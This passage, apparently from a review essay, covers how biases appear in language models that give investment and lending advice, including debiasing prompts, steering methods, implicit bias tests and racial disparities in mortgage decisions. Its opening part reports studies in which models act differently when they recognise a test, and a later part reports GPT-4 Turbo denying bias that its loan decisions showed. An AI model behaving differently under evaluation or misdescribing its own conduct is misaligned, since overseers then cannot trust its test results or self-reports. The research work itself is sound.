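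The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is more mixed, and most of it concerns safety tests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered the internal activity associated with test awareness and found significant changes in safety behaviour, which differed between models. How a model interprets the test's purpose also seems to matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of ability rather than a test of boundaries. By analogy, a model that treats a bond question as a maths problem might calculate expected values, while one that treats it as a psychology experiment might act like a textbook investor.

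Other studies found little change. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that in an earlier comparison of 25 models, compliance differed by more than 1 percent in only five. Jonnalagadda (2026) describes an experiment in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted sentences about being tested into models' reasoning, or removed them, with limited effect on behaviour. This result does not contradict Bose's, because editing a model's reasoning is a different intervention from naming the experiment in the prompt.

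### Contamination in economic games

Changing the payoffs of a famous experiment is another way to detect contamination. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, both get nothing if the responder rejects it, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the points. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who wants the most points should reject any offer below 40.

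Offers of 33 and 37 points show whether a model follows the new payoffs, because it should reject them under those payoffs but would accept them if it used the usual human threshold. Only one of 12 open-weight models put its threshold in the right place, and it was the only one trained specifically for reasoning. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which Bin Tareaf interprets as a memorised human threshold. The model may instead have adjusted only partly to the new payoffs, since it had no threshold in the ordinary game.

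A clearer case comes from testing the same model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate. People tend to defect more in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, but Qwen3-32B still defected in 32 percent of final rounds after cooperating in all the earlier ones. The new payoffs give no reason to defect, so a plausible explanation is that the model was imitating the usual pattern.

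A model's ability to name an experiment is a poor predictor of such imitation, and in Bin Tareaf's study it predicted none of the models' behaviour. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) also found little connection between the two in a trust game, in which one person sends some of their 10 dollars to another, the amount triples, and the recipient decides how much to return. They scored models from 0 to 1 on how likely the model and human data were to support the same conclusions.

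| Model | Named the trust game study | Trust game score | Named a study of moral judgment | Moral judgment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95% | 0.293 | 100% | 0.998 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 65% | 0.353 | 5% | 0.997 |

Both models usually identified the trust game but failed to reproduce its results, while gpt-oss-120B reproduced the moral judgment study almost perfectly despite rarely identifying it. Rewording the materials or removing names changed the average scores by at most 5.2 points. These checks cover only two studies and preserve the structure of each, so a model could still be following a learned script that it can't attribute to a source.

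They do suggest another reading of Bose's results, which come from the same model. If gpt-oss-120B can identify a famous study without reproducing it, it may also have recognised the textbook line task in the blind condition and answered correctly. Naming the experiment would then have had an effect beyond helping the model recognise it. Asking the model after each blind trial whether it knew the task would help test this.

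### What a blind condition fails to exclude

A blind prompt removes the name of the test but leaves its structure, so a model may still recognise the 1979 gambles. Even with invented content, a choice between a sure thing and a gamble with exactly the same expected value is unusual enough that the model may suspect a test.

Recognition of the experiment can also increase or reduce the bias a model shows. The model may reproduce a bias described in its training data, or it may give the approved answer because the training data describes the bias as an error. A bias found in the blind condition could therefore still come from the published experiment, and the absence of one could come from training on the approved answer. The second possibility is a particular problem for a bank, because a model that treats equivalent wordings alike in a recognisable test might not do so in a long conversation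 with a client.

A bias learned from training data may also appear outside experiments. If a model has learned that investors gamble to avoid losses, and applies this idea to clients' decisions without recognising any test, the clients still receive biased advice. Training-data contamination makes a test result doubtful mainly when the behaviour depends on features found only in tests.

Researchers can look for that dependence by placing the decision in realistic material, such as a client's correspondence and account statements, and by changing the numbers so that the textbook response becomes costly. For example, the loss-worded bond question could keep the 2,000-dollar loss from selling but give holding an equal chance of losing nothing or 6,000 dollars, so that holding loses 1,000 dollars more on average. A model that held in the bare question but sold in the realistic file would probably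 be responding to the appearance of a test.

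## Experiments that tell the model to avoid or adopt a bias

Some researchers explicitly tell the model to avoid a bias or to decide like a biased investor. The answers show how well the model follows the instruction. Researchers also need to ask the same questions without the instruction to find out how the model would have decided anyway.

### One sentence about being rational

Bini and colleagues put 16 classic questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. Six questions test preferences, including the 1979 gambles, and ten test beliefs. Each model answered every question 100 times, and the researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human mistake) or other.

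Without an instruction, the results depended on the type of question. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mainly rational answers to all ten belief questions but mainly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. Advanced models gave rational answers about beliefs 41 percentage points more often than older models of similar size, but rational answers about preferences 23 points less often. Large models also gave rational answers more often than small ones about beliefs, by 24 points, and less often about preferences, by 33 points. Bini and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models with statistics.

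They then added text to the start of the prompt. One version was the rational-investor instruction, and another told the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor. Two longer versions added help after the rational-investor instruction.

| Text added | Compared with | Questions | Change in rational answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational investor | No instruction | Preferences | +4.3 points |
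| Rational investor | No instruction | Beliefs | +3.3 points (borderline) |
| Retail investor | No instruction | Preferences | −3.9 points |
| Retail investor | No instruction | Beliefs | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Rational investor plus four-step procedure | Rational investor | Three on risk | −9.9 points (not significant) |
| Rational investor plus summary of human biases | Rational investor | Three on risk | −28.7 points |

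The rational-investor sentence helped only a little, with an average rise of 4.3 points across the 72 combinations of twelve models and six preference questions. That average could mean a slight improvement in all 72 combinations or a complete switch to rational answers in about three.

Even so, the small size of the change suggests that, without an instruction, the models' human-like answers don't come mostly from mistaking a psychology question for a request to imitate ordinary people. The rational-investor sentence should have cleared up that misunderstanding, yet most of the human-like answers remained.

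The rational-investor sentence also added 11.4 percentage points to the share of preference answers in which the models labelled their reasoning as analytical. The sentence's effect on rational answers almost disappeared once Bini and colleagues controlled for these labels and the models' confidence ratings, and they conclude that it works through both. But their reply template put the choice first and the label last. A language model writes its reply in order, so the label cannot have produced the choice and may only have been written to fit it.

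### A procedure and a summary of known mistakes

The four-step procedure told the models how to calculate expected utility from every possible level of wealth and specified a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Under such a function, a guaranteed 1,500 is always better than an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. The procedure therefore almost gave the models the answer that Bini and colleagues scored as rational for the 1979 gambles, yet the share of rational answers did not rise.

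The reply template may partly explain this. It put the choice before the explanation and limited the explanation to 50 words, which left the model little room to calculate before choosing. Newer models that reason step by step before replying could make better use of the same procedure.

The summary of human biases clearly made the results worse. It listed the main findings of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper and ended with an instruction to the model, as a rational investor, to avoid the mistakes described. Bini and colleagues attribute the 29-point fall to information overload. The model may instead have copied the summary's description of people as avoiding risk with gains and seeking it with losses, which is exactly the human-like answer to the 1979 gambles. GPT-4o similarly became more loss averse after reading an abstract that reported strong loss aversion.

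A separate forecasting task, in which models had to predict the next values of a random series, gives some support to the overload explanation. Large models made more biased short-term forecasts when the prompt gave the form of the equation behind the series than when it said only that the process was stable and random. The equation describes no human mistake that a model could copy. A researcher could separate the two explanations in the gambling questions by replacing the summary with an equally long text on an unrelated topic. If rational answers fell just as far, copying would be an unlikely cause.

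The size of the fall is also uncertain. The comparison contains more than 7,000 answers but only three questions, and Bini and colleagues treat each question as an independent unit. With only three units, the standard errors are unreliable and a fourth question could change the estimate considerably.

### Warnings about framing and anchoring

Newer models still show these biases. Schmitt reports that, besides the effects described earlier, Sirmans and colleagues found sunk cost effects in their study of 48 models. Two studies from autumn 2026 address the separate question of whether newer models respond better to a warning.

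Zaynab Shahid's *Cognitive Mirrors*, summarised in Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026), compared plain questions with versions that named a bias, defined it and told the model to resist it. The results cover Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, with ten scenarios for each bias. Wording a question in terms of gains raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points without the warning and 54 points with it, so the implicit-explicit gap was −1 point.

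For anchoring, estimates were 1.9 times as large after a high number as after a low one, and the warning reduced this factor to 1.6. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), but this is only weak evidence that warnings don't work. A reduction of this size would be worthwhile, and ten scenarios are too few to detect it reliably.

Shahid's framing result looks very different from Bose's, where naming the experiment created a large framing effect in gpt-oss-120B. Shahid's warning both named the bias and told the model to resist it. The name could have increased the effect while the instruction reduced it, leaving the total unchanged. Separating the two influences would require a third version of the prompt that names and defines framing without asking the model to do anything about it.

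CFA Institute tested warnings on investment questions. James Tait and Brian Pisaneschi sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models, covering ten scenarios such as credit defaults, stress tests and portfolio performance. In one scenario, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), they described the same annual figures as either 77 percent client retention or 23 percent churn, the share of clients who leave.

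Neither defining framing bias in the prompt nor telling the model to avoid bias significantly reduced the effect. Manually rewriting the prompt to present both the positive and the negative side reduced it most. A second language model, which looked for biased prompts and rewrote them, helped in most settings. Its success varied with the scenario and with how much reasoning the model did, and it did no better than the manual method. CFA Institute's summary ranks the methods but gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much they differ in practice.

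Presenting both sides works differently from a warning because it removes most of the difference in wording between the prompts. If both mention 77 percent retention and 23 percent churn, the model has little to react to. The standard form for probabilities that Zhang and colleagues used works in the same way. The definition did not change the wording, so its failure is better evidence about the model's own sensitivity.

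### Why some instructions are easier to follow

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that debiasing instructions can reduce one bias and worsen another. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four families of bias. For bias caused by the order of the options, the instructions improved a measure of independence from order by 40.5 percent. For judgment biases such as anchoring and sunk costs, they lowered accuracy by 4.4 percent, where accuracy means giving the same answer with and without the biasing detail.

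One possible reason is that the prompt contains the information needed to correct for order but not for framing. A model given a list of options can compare them all regardless of their positions. But if the prompt gives only "23 percent churn", the model can't compare its answer with the one it would have given to "77 percent retention", so a warning doesn't help it determine whether its assessment is off, or by how much. It might overcorrect, or become more cautious about everything.

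Zhang and colleagues' more successful instruction, to work out the chances of both success and failure, fits this account because it supplies the missing half of the comparison. A general warning does not specify that step. The four-step procedure failed, so detailed steps are not always enough, although the reply template may have kept models from carrying them out.

### Profiles that ask for a bias

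Researchers who want to simulate investors instead tell the model to adopt a bias. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, gave models six investor profiles: rational, loss-averse, overconfident, herding-prone, extrapolative (expecting trends to continue), and inclined to judge companies by their resemblance to successful ones. Each profile went through eight experiments with 100 simulated investors per model, which produced 24,000 pairs of investor and scenario across five models. Yee and Koh excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash from their main analysis because of problems reading its answers, leaving 19,200 pairs from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

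Yee and Koh invented the assets, prices, earnings and news to limit contamination. In the loss-aversion experiment, the investor could accept or refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning a varying amount. The loss-aversion coefficient λ was between 1.12 and 1.90 at baseline and rose to 3.00 with the loss-averse profile. An investor who otherwise values money in proportion to its amount would therefore demand a possible win of 300 dollars to accept the bet, instead of 112 to 190. The herding-prone profile raised the herding rate to 90 percent, above the 65 to 75 percent that Yee and Koh take as the human range. The disposition effect was close to zero at baseline.

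Yee and Koh describe the baseline results as a "systematic rationality bias". However, their baseline is the rational profile, which describes an analytical investor who relies on expected values and Bayes' law. The models therefore showed a near-zero disposition effect when asked to be rational, and they may behave differently by default.

An invented example shows what this design leaves out:

| | λ with no profile | λ with rational profile | λ with loss-averse profile |
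|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Yee and Koh's method would give the same results for both models, although only model B is loss averse without being told to be. The change from 1.0 to 3.0 measures steerability, which is how far an instruction can move the model's decisions. An unbiased model can be highly steerable because it only has to work out what a loss-averse person would choose and choose that. Steerability is useful in a simulation, but it is not evidence of how the same model would advise a client without a profile.

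Yee and Koh are mainly interested in steerability. They compare a language model to a thermometer and require, for instance, that a stronger profile produce a stronger bias and that repeated measurements agree. A model with no default bias could meet all of these conditions. A thermostat might be a closer comparison, since the researcher chooses the setting and then checks whether the model reaches it.

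The upper end of the baseline range hints at a default tendency. An investor who decides by expected value should have a λ of 1, but at least one model told to decide this way reached 1.90. The model may have remained loss averse despite the instruction, or it may have shown ordinary caution about risk. Yee and Koh call the baseline values low because they use a human benchmark of 2.25. Compared with the two lower meta-analytic estimates mentioned earlier, the baseline models were about as loss averse as people, or more so.

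### Simulated traders who avoid switching

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated traders given traits with traders given a neutral description. Half of the 32 traders began as technical traders, who rely on price patterns, and half as fundamental traders, who study company accounts. Each had some combination of four traits: loss aversion, herding, sensitivity to the other style's profits, and sensitivity to mispriced stocks. They traded five real stocks using data from 2024 and decided every ten trading days whether to change style.

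For each trait, Li and colleagues compared the 16 traders who had it with the 16 who did not. The table shows the share of all possible pairs in which the trader with the trait behaved more as theory predicts than the trader without it. A value of 0.50 means the trait made no difference.

| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
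| Herding | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Other style's profits | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Mispriced shares | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Only the loss-aversion description had a significant effect in all four models. Two of the other 12 results were barely significant (p = 0.04) and could easily have arisen by chance in that many tests. Describing an investor to a model therefore doesn't always produce the matching behaviour, which is a warning for anyone who uses models as investors in a simulated market.

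The loss-aversion score gives a trader points for keeping the same style after returns fall and none for switching, so a trader who dislikes any kind of change can score high without reacting to losses at all. A fall from a 5 percent gain to a 3 percent gain also counts, although the trader has lost nothing. Comparing how often traders switched after good and bad periods would separate loss aversion from general reluctance to change. Whichever of these the score reflects, the difference between the two groups comes from the description, so it again measures steerability.

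### Side effects of asking for risk aversion

In Yee and Koh's study, the loss-averse profile also increased anchoring, so a profile can evidently change more than the trait it describes. The profile was about protecting capital and did not mention numbers, but the correlation between the first number and the final estimate rose to 0.67.

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, looked for such side effects inside Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. As a model processes text, it represents many concepts at once as overlapping patterns in a few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts these patterns into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

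Chen and colleagues first listed 46 financial topics and had a language model generate texts about each. They then matched features to the topics that activated them most strongly and selectively, which reduced 131,072 features to 7,278 relevant ones. Finally, they raised the activity of a feature labelled "Risk Aversion" while the model chose between investments. They call this feature steering and compare it with prompt steering, in which the prompt tells the model to be more risk-averse.

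Prompting and feature steering both increased the activity linked to risk aversion. The prompts also changed activity linked to many unrelated concepts, some by about as much as risk aversion, while feature steering had much smaller side effects. The comparison is somewhat biased towards feature steering, because the autoencoder used for steering was also used to measure the side effects.

Chen and colleagues provide more independent evidence from a test of behaviour. They offered the model two projects with identical risk but different values, so risk aversion could not explain choosing the less valuable one. The model chose the more valuable project at every strength of feature steering they tried. When they used increasingly strong prompts instead, it eventually chose the less valuable project, and activity linked to capital budgeting fell. The prompt had made the model worse at comparing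 projects as well as more cautious.

Prompt steering was also hard to control. Asking the model to be 1, 2 or 3 percent more risk-averse made the probability of choosing a risky investment jump abruptly, whereas feature steering changed it gradually. An effect size from a single profile may therefore depend heavily on how strongly the researcher worded the profile, since slightly stronger wording could turn almost no effect into a very large one.

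Chen and colleagues also used feature steering to reduce a tendency the model showed without any instruction, which was to classify company news as positive. Lowering a feature linked to positive sentiment reduced positive classifications, and the shares whose news was still classed as positive earned higher returns. Steering also raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 4.24 to 4.51 for a portfolio that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. Prompting the model to be less optimistic lowered the ratio below its level without steering.

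A stricter cut-off will usually leave stronger candidates, even if the original cut-off was reasonable, so higher returns alone don't prove that the model had been too optimistic. Comparing the share of news classed as positive with the share followed by gains would test optimism more directly.

### Detecting an instruction instead of a bias

Huang and colleagues tried to find biases inside models with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to distinguish two conditions. In their first experiment, both sets of prompts contained a biasing detail, and one set also contained an instruction to think carefully and rely on facts. The probes distinguished the two sets more than 99 percent of the time, but on closer inspection they were detecting whether the prompt contained the instruction.

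Huang and colleagues then gave both sets similar guidance. One version told the model that examples of similar situations are often reliable guides, and the other that they are not. The probes were still right 97.8 percent of the time on average. Both sets now contained an instruction, but the two versions gave opposite advice, so a probe could succeed by detecting which advice the prompt contained, whatever effect that advice had on the model's decisions.

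Their attempt to remove the bias raises a similar problem. They averaged the difference in internal activity between the two sets of prompts and subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered. This reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. But changing the activity in random directions also reduced them, and the directions learned from the prompts did only 1.6 percent better. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in almost any way. For judgment biases in Qwen2.5-72B, the disturbance also lowered performance on 25 other benchmarks by an average of 19 percentage points.

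### A dial for buying and selling

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, began by measuring the lean that a model has before anyone tries to change it. For each of 427 shares, they gave the model equal numbers of matched arguments for and against the company, in random order, and asked whether to buy or sell. The score is

π = (buy decisions − sell decisions) / (buy decisions + sell decisions).

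A model that buys 60 times and sells 40 times has a π of 0.2. The prompt contains no investor profile and no instruction to adopt a bias, so this score is closer to the model's default tendency than any score obtained with a profile.

They then looked for a single neuron, one of the many numbers that a model calculates at each layer, that could control this lean:

1. They calculated how strongly a small change in each neuron would affect the model's preference for buying over selling, and kept the most influential ones.
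2. On half the shares, they added various constants to each remaining neuron and recorded the resulting π.
3. From these results, they worked out which constant should produce each of several target scores.
4. They tested those constants on the other half of the shares and chose the neuron that came closest to the targets.

In all five models tested, turning this "dial" moved π steadily in one direction, and in four of them it could take the model from nearly always selling to nearly always buying. This result is more convincing than a general fall in biased answers, because random disturbance is unlikely to produce such precise control in both directions. It does not show that the chosen neuron is the source of the lean, because other neurons worked almost as well. In Qwen3-8B, steering with the best neuron gave a root mean square error of 0.038 from the targets, compared with 0.048 and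 0.054 for the next two.

The dial is another form of steering, so using it to make a model sell everything is no more evidence of a hidden tendency to sell than getting the model to follow a pessimistic profile. The study's evidence about default behaviour is the score at the dial's zero setting, where Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Scout had the strongest leans, both towards buying. Bringing them to neutral changed 29.6 and 32.5 percent of their decisions, respectively. Since each switch from buying to selling lowers the balance of buys over sells by two decisions, Qwen3-8B's original score was at most about 2 × 0.296 = 0.59, which means it chose to buy at most about 80 percent of the time.

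A lean towards buying is not necessarily a bias, because shares have tended to rise over long periods and a model could have good reason to buy when the arguments are evenly balanced. Park and colleagues define neutral as equal numbers of buy and sell decisions, but do not treat that balance as the best policy. Calling the lean a bias would require a stated goal and time horizon, and evidence that buying so often serves that goal badly.

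The lean affects more than the final choice. When the model could search for information itself, adjusting the lean also changed what it looked for and which evidence it used. A test that supplies balanced evidence may therefore understate how much a lean affects real research, where the model helps choose the evidence.

Park and colleagues also compared the dial with a matching instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The instruction gradually lost its influence as the conversation grew longer, but the dial kept its effect. This suggests another way to look for a default lean. A researcher could tell a model to favour buying in one long conversation and selling in another, and track π as the instructions lose influence. If π settled at the same value in both conversations and in a third with no instruction, that value would be good evidence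 of the model's own lean in that setting.

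## Experiments that compare direct questions with choices

A model that is asked whether it is loss averse may describe itself incorrectly, or may just repeat the answer that its training favours. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, who may hide an attitude or be unaware of it, so they compare explicit measures, such as surveys, with implicit ones, such as timed sorting tasks.

### From reaction times to word pairs

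The best-known implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test, which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. People sort words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share a key with unpleasant ones. In another, the pairings are swapped. Someone who sorts faster in the first round presumably associates flowers more strongly with pleasantness.

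Language models have no reaction times comparable to people's, so researchers ask them to pair words, a method described in the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025). In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave models two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asked which one went with each word in a list. They also had the models make decisions about people. They found stereotyped answers in eight models that pass standard bias tests, across four social categories (race, gender, religion and health) and 21 stereotypes, such as the link between men and science. Decisions that compared two people showed more bias than decisions about one person at a time.

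A model's word pairs also helped predict its decisions. But Bai and colleagues measured this correlation by putting both tasks in one prompt, so the model's stereotyped pairs were already in its context when it decided. The pairs may therefore have caused some of the bias in the decisions.

### Associations and agreement ratings

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit and explicit prompts in two versions of Llama 3 70B. The base version was trained only to continue text, while the aligned version was trained further to be helpful and harmless. The 9,232 prompts paired "black" and "white" with negative or positive traits, guilty or innocent phrases, and weapons or harmless objects. In an implicit prompt, the model had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". In an explicit prompt, it had to say how much it agreed that black is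 related to revolver and white to wallet.

| Llama 3 70B | Implicit: matched "black" with the negative word | Explicit: agreed with the negative link |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.1% | 49.6% |
| Aligned | 91.4% | 8.1% |
| Unbiased answers | 50% | 0% |

Alignment raised the implicit score and lowered the explicit one. The two scores have different zero points, because an unbiased model would match words at random in the implicit test and reject every stereotyped statement in the explicit one. Relative to these zero points, the base model was more biased under explicit prompts (49.6 points against 14.1), and the aligned model was more biased under implicit ones (41.4 against 8.1). The base model's explicit score is hard to interpret, though, because a model that answered at random without understanding the rating task might also agree about half the time.

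Sun and colleagues matched the prompts closely for length and wording, but the implicit prompts ask for an association and the explicit ones for a rating, so the task changes along with the implicitness. A model can reject a stereotyped statement when rating it, but the matching task requires it to assign every word. The researchers also turned off random sampling, so even a very slight lean would produce the same match every time. The 91.4 percent figure therefore measures how often the model leaned towards the stereotype, not how strongly.

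A better comparison keeps the matching task but makes race more obvious. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's score fell from 91.4 to 38.5 percent, below the unbiased level. When they made clear that the words meant colours, the score was 93.6 percent. The aligned model had apparently read "black" and "white" as colours in the original task.

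The researchers conclude that a model's safeguards don't activate when it doesn't detect race. In a smaller Llama model, replacing the internal representation of the two words with one taken from a text about race reduced biased matches from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. This supports their account, but some of the original matches may have had little to do with race, because revolvers are often black and English uses "black" in many negative expressions.

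### Decisions by invented people

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) compared direct questions with simulated decisions. They had a model invent 100 people for each of several genders, ethnic groups and political views, then decide as each person whether, for instance, to leave home before a possible flood. The bias score is the difference between the highest and lowest shares of a group choosing an action. For the direct question, they told the model that someone had left home and asked which group the person most likely belonged to, with "unknown" as an option.

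| Model | Bias in direct answers | Bias in simulated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.808 | 0.069 |
| GPT-4o | 0.083 | 0.549 |

The scores are averages over 12 combinations of a scenario and a type of group. GPT-4o's average of 0.083 is consistent with a score of 1, the maximum, on one combination and zero on the other eleven. In the combination with the high score, GPT-4o answered all 500 times that a person who joined a protest was politically liberal. Its direct answers were therefore completely one-sided in one case and apparently neutral in the others, rather than slightly biased throughout.

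In the decision task, the model predicts what a woman would do, while in the direct question it judges whether someone who did it is a woman. Only the direct question allows "unknown", and the score leaves those answers out. GPT-3's simulated people mostly acted alike whatever their description, so its low score for decisions doesn't show that it is fairer. Some of the increase in that score between GPT-3 and GPT-4o may therefore come from better role-play.

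The descriptions also contributed to the differences between groups. When inventing each person, the model had to consider how likely that person would be to leave home in an emergency, so it had partly made the decision in advance. Without this step, GPT-4o's decisions about the flood showed no significant differences by gender or ethnicity. Its decisions were also inconsistent. On average, 73 percent of the people it described by gender left home, but only 39 percent of those it described by political view, although every real person has both a gender and a political view. The experiment is better evidence of how GPT-4o portrays a typical member of a group than of how it would treat a client.

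### Hinted and stated identity in the same question

*ImplicitBBQ* avoids this change of task by asking the same question whether it states a group or hints at it. A prompt might mention an old man and a younger one, or say that Person A has wrinkles and Person B has smooth skin, then ask who has trouble remembering things. In the ambiguous versions, nothing answers the question, so the correct reply is "unknown". The bias score is the share of replies other than "unknown" multiplied by how far those replies favour the stereotype, on a scale from −1 to 1.

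| Model | Bias, stated | Bias, hinted | "Unknown", stated | "Unknown", hinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open-weight models | 0.05 | 0.31 | 87% | 27% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.02 | 0.10 | 98% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.06 | 0.03 | 97% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.09 | 89% | 42% |

The implicit-explicit gap is 0.26 for the open-weight models and close to zero for the three closed models, at 0.08, −0.03 and −0.03. The closed models are small and inexpensive. The researchers tested them on only 600 questions, so gaps this small may be due to chance.

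A closed model can have a gap near zero and still respond differently to hints and statements. GPT-5-mini answered "unknown" less than half as often when the group was hinted at as when it was stated, but its other answers were not very stereotyped. It named someone in 58 percent of replies and scored 0.09, which implies that about 58 percent of the replies naming someone fitted the stereotype. For Llama 3.3 70B, which named someone in 79 percent of replies and scored 0.39, the figure is about 75 percent.

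The open-weight models were at least 93 percent accurate when given hints about irrelevant things, such as a blue pen, so an extra sentence alone did not cause their errors. However, a blue pen is obviously unrelated to memory, while a reader might assume that someone who mentions wrinkles before asking about memory thinks wrinkles matter. As with gain and loss wording, some of the effect could come from an inference about why the prompt includes the detail.

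### Race in mortgage applications

In a mortgage experiment, stating an applicant's race had a larger effect than implying it. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and gave each one three different credit scores. The prompts either stated the applicant's race on a separate line ("Race: Black" or "Race: White") or implied it through a name or city. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had to approve or reject each loan and choose an interest rate.

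| How the prompt conveyed race | Fewer approvals for Black applicants | Higher interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Implied by name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| Implied by city | Not significant | 0.06 points |
| Stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | About 0 | 0.14 points |

When a name implies race, the implicit-explicit gap for approvals is −7.2 points, which probably isn't fully explained by names being a weaker signal than statements. Bowen and colleagues used only names that more than 80 percent of people in a survey had associated with one race. If GPT-4 Turbo interpreted names as those people did, and responded in proportion to the probability that an applicant was Black, the names should have reduced approvals by at least about (0.8 − 0.2) × 8.5 = 5.1 points. The actual reduction was 1.3 points. The model may rarely have inferred race from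 names, or a line labelled "Race" may have suggested that race was relevant to the decision.

Several differences between the studies might explain why stating the group reduced bias in *ImplicitBBQ* but increased it in the mortgage study. *ImplicitBBQ* accepts "unknown" as an answer, while the mortgage prompt allowed only a decision and an interest rate. Claude 3 Opus often did not comply and gave a usable answer for only 74 percent of applicants described as Black, compared with nearly all white applicants. *ImplicitBBQ* also adapts a well-known bias test, so models may have learned to answer its explicit questions carefully. The models differ in age too, as all eight in the mortgage study date from 2023 or 2024.

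The results also depended on the outcome measured. The two Llama 3 models approved at least 99 percent of applications, which left almost no room for a difference in approvals. Yet all eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants.

This effect is hard to defend as a reasonable inference, unlike some changes after gain or loss wording. In a separate set of real loans, Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments. The instruction to avoid bias worked much better than the warnings about framing described earlier, perhaps because a model can ignore a line about race.

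They also asked GPT-4 Turbo directly whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. It replied that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals," but its decisions contradicted this. A single reply is weak evidence of what the model usually says about itself, though a bank that relied on such an assurance would have missed an 8.5-point difference.

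### Stated probabilities and investment choices

Zheng's experiment with irrelevant images compares models' choices between the stock and the bond with their answers to a direct question about how likely the stock is to be good. The eight GPT models made 4,800 choices in total, each after one of 691 images that human volunteers had rated from very negative to very positive.

| | Change per tenth of the images, ranked by rating | Lowest tenth to highest |
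|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the stock | 1.68 points | 15.1 points |
| Stated probability that the stock is good | 0.03 points | 0.3 points |

Zheng multiplies the first figure by ten to get the 16.8 points reported earlier, but going from the lowest tenth to the highest takes only nine steps.

Positive images hardly changed the models' stated probabilities, which suggests that the error arises when a model turns a belief into a decision, not from overestimating the stock's chances. A rise of one point in the stated probability went with a rise of about one point in the share choosing the stock, so the 0.3-point change would explain only about 2 percent of the effect on choices. A company that checked only the stated probabilities would therefore find almost no sign of the error.

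Timing is another feature of the experiment that could have produced this split. The models chose soon after seeing the image but stated a probability only after learning the stock's latest result. The image's effect on a model's belief could have faded before Zheng asked for the probability. When Zheng asked straight after the image, the stated probabilities shifted, which fits this explanation, but the shift was small. Choices still moved much more than the stated probabilities implied, so timing probably explains only part of the difference.

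Another difference is that the probability question has a correct answer, which the model can calculate from the stock's record. Zheng told the models that this answer existed and promised a hypothetical reward for coming within 5 percent of it. The choice required a single word and left more room for associations to influence the answer. A fairer comparison might be to ask the model for the highest price it would pay for the stock, which is also a number but involves preferences as well as beliefs.

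Even without images, the models chose the stock more often than their own probabilities justified. They still did so when Zheng called the investments "Asset 1" and "Asset 2", and when the prompt told them to base the choice only on their stated probability. Some models may have ignored the bond's guaranteed payment and bought the stock whenever it seemed more likely to be good than bad, instead of applying the 80 percent threshold worked out earlier. If so, the error came from their decision rule, and the images may have increased it without causing it.

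In a further experiment, Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented text. A copy trained on positive financial news chose the stock 59 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for one trained on negative news. Restaurant reviews had a smaller effect, with 51 percent after positive reviews and 42 percent after negative ones. But the positive reviews also raised the stated probabilities, so irrelevant material can change a model's beliefs.

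### Stated preferences and later behaviour

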